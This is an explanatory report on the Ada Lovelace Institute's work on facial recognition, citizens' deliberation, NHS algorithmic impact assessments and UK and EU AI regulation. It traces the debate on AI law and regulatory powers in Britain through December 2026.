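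A more serious difficulty is that the organiser chooses the question and much of the evidence. The institute had called for a moratorium on facial recognition in 2019, before it recruited the Council's members. It guarded against bias by inviting speakers from both sides, appointing an oversight group that included the police and industry, and paying for an independent evaluation. Their conclusions were also more moderate than a campaign group's would have been. They saw benefits in police use and did not think a sweeping ban would solve the problem.

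The institute published the Council's recommendations as a range of conclusions and did not seek agreement across all its members, so the recommendations do not show how many members supported each one. Some conflict with each other. One group asked for 99% accuracy in police systems and another for 100%. No system can guarantee 100%, and the Croydon cameras could reach 99% and still produce many false alerts. Deliberation is better at establishing what people value and fear than at setting technical standards. Members of the LGBTQI+ workshop felt that the Council had discussed racism more fully than prejudice against gay and transgender people.

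Ryder supported using citizens' juries as evidence for policy and called the Council's recommendations thoughtful, but warned that public approval should not replace legal protection. A majority may accept surveillance that mainly affects a minority, so Parliament and regulators have to protect basic rights whatever the results of a survey or citizens' council.

### What changed because of the institute's work?

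The clearest effect was on the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data regulator. While drafting guidance on biometrics, the ICO considered the Council's recommendations and went back to the Council's members for their views. Biometric Update's *UK citizens biometrics council says ICO guidance is a step* reports that 30 people took part in late 2022. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the Public* (2023) quotes the ICO's acknowledgement that the discussions "have helped us in framing what the law expects organisations to do". This is direct evidence of influence, but the influence was modest because guidance explains existing law and cannot add to it. The members doubted that the ICO would enforce the guidance effectively, and they suggested new laws.

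The survey is also part of the government's own evidence. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, published on the government's website, cites its finding that around 70% of people support police use in criminal investigations. The citation is accurate, but the institute might have preferred the 49% figure for day-to-day policing, which is more relevant to cameras in the street.

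The link to the 2026 plans is much weaker. The introduction to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) credits the consultation, a survey of 3,920 adults, meetings with interested groups and a public dialogue with under-represented communities, but does not name the institute. The institute may have helped to make public dialogue a normal part of such decisions, though the Home Office does not say so.

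The plans also have other good explanations. The Court of Appeal had found the legal framework deficient, and the ICO had called for a binding code in October 2019, before the Council first met. Some police officers also wanted clearer law. The institute added detailed proposals and evidence of what informed citizens wanted, but the government would probably have had to legislate eventually even without them.

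The institute had no visible success on timing. The Council, Ryder and the institute all wanted the law settled before the technology spread, but police forces expanded its use first. Parliament will therefore be writing rules for an established practice, which is harder to restrict than a trial.

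## What has the institute argued about regulating AI?

The institute has argued since 2021 that Britain needs laws written for AI, and regulators with the money and powers to enforce them. At first it expected existing regulators to do most of the enforcing. By 2026 it wanted a dedicated AI regulator that could attach conditions to a model's release. Conservative and Labour ministers have both preferred to rely on the laws and regulators Britain already has, and as of December 2026 the government has not introduced an AI bill.

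### Regulate to innovate

In September 2021 the UK government published a National AI Strategy, which promised a white paper (a formal policy statement) on regulating AI. According to Inside Privacy's *The UK Government publishes its AI strategy*, a digital minister stressed that the government meant to keep regulation to a minimum and use existing structures, reasoning that lighter rules encourage innovation. Five months earlier the European Commission had proposed strict rules for "high risk" AI.

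The institute argued the opposite that November, while Shah was on its board. In *Regulate to innovate*, Farmer and Parker (2021) argued that Britain would need clear rules to embrace AI on terms that benefit people and society. Such rules would be difficult to write, because a single set for all AI would be too vague to guide a hospital or a bank, but if every regulator wrote its own, the rules would overlap in some places and leave gaps in others.

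Farmer and Parker proposed a central government body that would develop general statutory rules, which each regulator would turn into a code of practice for its own sector. For example, a general rule might require that people be able to challenge automated decisions, and the financial regulator would then specify what a bank must do for someone it refuses a loan. They also wanted more money for regulators and formal arrangements for sharing expertise.

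The white paper came out in March 2023, about a year late. It gave regulators five principles to apply in their own sectors, including fairness and transparency, and promised some central coordination. This was roughly the structure that Farmer and Parker had proposed, but without the statute that would have made the principles legally binding.

### The EU's AI Act

The institute also tried to improve the European proposal. The Commission had borrowed its approach from product safety law, under which a manufacturer checks a product before selling it. In March 2022 the institute published an expert opinion by Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law. The institute's *GDC submission* to the United Nations later cited this opinion, along with the institute's own recommendations for amending the Commission's draft.

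Edwards thought the comparison with products failed because several organisations can shape one AI system. One company may train a general model, another may build recruitment software on it, and an employer may then adjust the software and use it on job applicants. The draft put most of the duties on whoever first placed the system on the market. It gave the applicants no right to complain, listed high-risk uses without explaining what made them risky, and did not require a full assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Edwards proposed spreading duties along the supply chain, giving rights to the people affected, setting criteria for risk and requiring the missing assessment.

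The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, partly addressed most of these points. It lets people complain to an authority and ask for an explanation of certain decisions, puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, and requires public bodies and some companies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. It is impossible to tell how much the institute contributed, because members of the European Parliament and many campaign groups were pressing for similar changes.

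### The impact assessment for NHS scans

The institute's most practical work in these years was for the NHS AI Lab, which was planning a National Medical Imaging Platform, a large collection of scans that researchers and companies could use to train and test software. Such software could find disease earlier, but if the scans come mostly from one kind of patient, it may miss disease in others. Data protection checks cover privacy and medical device rules cover safety, but neither includes a general assessment of who would gain from a project and who might lose.

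An algorithmic impact assessment is meant to identify a system's possible effects before anyone uses it. Under an agreement described in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *MoU for algorithmic impact assessment project* (2021), the institute interviewed likely users of a health data platform, drafted an assessment process and tested it with interested groups. The institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) presented the result as the first known detailed proposal for using such an assessment to control access to health data.

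The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) explains the process to teams that want images for research, to train a new medical product or to test an existing one. It works like this:

1. The team fills in a questionnaire, which the guide calls a reflexive exercise. It describes the project's purpose, who will use the system, who could be harmed and what the team would do about it.
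2. The platform's Data Access Committee reads the answers and decides which applications go forward.
3. The team presents its project at a workshop, where a panel of patients and members of the public discusses the possible benefits and harms.
4. The team revises its answers in light of what the panel said.
5. The committee decides whether to grant access, looking at the risks and at whether the team has a satisfactory plan for reducing them.
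6. The completed assessment goes online for anyone to read.
7. The team returns to the assessment as the project changes.

Suppose a company wants chest X-rays to train software that moves urgent cases to the top of a radiologist's list. In its questionnaire, the company would have to consider what happens if the software puts a seriously ill patient at the bottom. A patient on the panel might ask whether the software works on images from portable machines, which hospitals use for people too ill to stand. If the company had no good answer, the committee could refuse to give it the images.

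The process can stop a project only through that refusal, which is a fairly strong power because a company can't easily assemble a national collection of scans by itself. Most ethics checklists have no comparable means of enforcement. But the committee has less power over a company that already has the data, and none over one that trains its software on scans from elsewhere. The team also writes its own assessment and has an obvious interest in playing down the harms. The panel and the publication requirement are meant to counter this, but they work only if the panel understands the project well enough to ask difficult questions.

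NHS England agreed to try it. Computer Weekly's *NHS England works with Ada Lovelace Institute to tackle AI bias* reported a pilot covering the proposed platform and an existing collection, the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database. The NHS Transformation Directorate's *Governing the use of data for AI* described the trial as part of the process for requesting data. The outcome is unclear, and there is no public sign that the committee ever refused or changed a project because of an assessment.

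### Do existing regulators cover AI?

Shah had probably left the board by the end of 2022, so everything from here on falls after his time.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (July 2023) assessed the white paper on coverage, capability and urgency. The institute considered whether some regulator is responsible wherever AI could cause harm, whether the regulators have the powers, staff and money for the job, and whether the government is acting quickly enough.

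The plan did worst on coverage. Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reported the institute's finding that "large swathes" of the economy were unregulated or only partly regulated, so it was not clear who would scrutinise AI there. In recruitment, for example, the data regulator can look at how an employer's software handles personal information, and the equality regulator can look at discrimination, but no regulator oversees hiring as a whole. A rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. Policing and education had a patchwork of regulators, and much of central government's own activity had no regulator.

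The institute pointed out that checking AI systems is expensive technical work, and that the government was giving regulators more of it without matching funds. It also objected to ministers' plan to wait at least a year to see how the voluntary principles worked, while companies were already building general-purpose models into their products.

The institute made 18 recommendations to the government and its new Foundation Model Taskforce. It called for a legal duty on regulators to take account of the principles, more funding for regulators, and mandatory reporting by developers of the most powerful models. It also suggested an AI ombudsman to help people who did not know which regulator to approach, and asked ministers to reconsider a bill that would have weakened data protection.

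The government kept the principles voluntary and in February 2024 offered regulators £10 million to build their expertise. The data bill lapsed when the prime minister called an election. The taskforce has grown into the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's main complaint is now that this body lacks legal powers.

### The institute's position in 2025 and 2026

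The Ada Lovelace Institute summed up that complaint in July 2026. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that it praised the AI Security Institute's technical ability but noted that the testing body depends on companies' cooperation and has no link to regulatory action. If the body's testers find a dangerous flaw, they can tell the developer and ministers, but nobody has a clear power to stop the model's release. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wants a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to hand over models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when harm is discovered.

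This goes well beyond *Regulate to innovate*, which would have left existing regulators to apply the rules. The institute had already made the same shift on biometrics.

The institute has also addressed the government's own use of AI. Its *Measuring Up* warned that public services may take up AI faster than anyone can evaluate it, as Horton (2026) reported in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*. Policymakers had written many principles and frameworks but paid much less attention to whether these work. The criticism applies equally to the institute's favoured tools, including the NHS assessment.

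The institute also relies heavily on evidence about public opinion. It ran a national survey of attitudes to AI with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2022 and repeated it in late 2024. In the second survey, of 3,513 UK adults, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the first. 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025) reported later polling by the institute in which 89% supported an independent AI regulator.

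Politicians have used these results. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has proposed his own AI bill, wrote in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) that the institute "perfectly puts it" when it calls current policy out of step with public attitudes.

The surveys show that the public wants regulation, and that more people wanted it in 2024 than in 2022. They are less informative about how strongly people want it. Almost anyone will support an independent regulator if the question mentions no cost, and a respondent who favours one may still care far more about hospital waiting lists.

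### The case for lighter rules

Ministers and technology companies have made a serious case against a general AI law. The risks of AI depend on where people use it, and the regulators of medicines, banks and aircraft already understand those fields. A single law would need a definition of AI that could be out of date within a few years, and small companies would find it harder to comply than large ones. When the white paper appeared, Google DeepMind welcomed its context-based approach to regulation as a way for the rules to keep up with the technology.

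Events in Europe give this case some support. Britain had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, which the EU was moving to amend. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) noted that EU legislators had provisionally agreed in May on a "Digital Omnibus" for AI, which the Commission had proposed to simplify the Act and delay some of its rules.

The Labour government accepts part of the institute's argument. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) welcomed the government's first King's Speech and urged ministers to introduce a bill as soon as practicable, but none came. Parker recounts in *Great public expectations* that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill" at the end of 2025.

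Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has claimed that Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacks the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a leading language model there. He saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill."

This is a weak argument. John Buyers, a technology lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought the minister was "overstating the position". A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is not the same as a ban. The argument also concerns only models trained in Britain, while the British public mostly uses models trained abroad. Getty Images, a picture agency, had to drop the training claim in its case against Stability AI because it had no evidence that any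 training took place in the UK.

In response to the broader case, the institute argues that sector regulators are necessary but not sufficient. They do not cover the gaps between sectors, and they deal with a model only after someone has built it into a product, when its flaws may already have spread to hundreds of other products. Parker's slogan is that AI should be "safe before sale", and she argues that the public will not trust it otherwise.

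The first half of that reply is convincing, because expertise in banking or medicine doesn't give a regulator access to an unreleased model. The claim about confidence is weaker. In the 2024 survey, 40% of people had already used a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, although Britain had no AI law. People evidently adopt technology that they would like the government to regulate. Safety rules may be worth having even if they don't increase adoption, and the institute's case would be stronger if it relied less on the promise that they will.

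### British policy in December 2026

The King's Speech of May 2026 listed 37 bills but included no further regulation of AI. Since then, two parliamentary committees have publicly supported legislation.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee of MPs and peers found the law "patchy and confused", much as the institute had in 2023. It complained that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even when the developers are better placed to prevent harm. Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and a ban on software that infers people's emotions.

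Two months later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concentrated on the most advanced models. It identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models for testing, require incident reports or halt a model's deployment. The institute had asked in July for similar powers to obtain models for testing and to halt deployment.

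Ministers have become slightly more open to further regulation. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported that a government spokesperson said in September that "we should not assume" the existing framework will always be enough, and Narayan (2026) told the business committee that the full range of interventions remained under consideration. In October the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described it as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause in that form, the government could gain one of the powers the institute wants without an AI bill, though ministers rather than an independent regulator would hold it.

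On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, a group of Commons committee chairs, that humans must keep control of AI. He quoted a warning from the AI Security Institute that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The principles cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use.

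Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about a British AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come first. Burnham also acknowledged that the cyber security bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. Ten days earlier, the government had again emphasised the role of existing regulators in its reply to the human rights committee.

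There is a reasonable argument for this order. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, so Britain has limited power over them acting alone, and a common standard would be harder to avoid. Some of the companies now want governments to act. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister said that people in the AI laboratories had told the government "that intervention is needed". This undercuts the older claim that any binding rule would drive the laboratories away.

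But an international agreement would do little for the rejected job applicant, whose problem is a gap between British regulators that Parliament could close at any time. An agreement may also take a long time. Burnham hopes to reach one at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he accepts that governments may have to introduce safeguards sooner. The British government has set no date for a bill.
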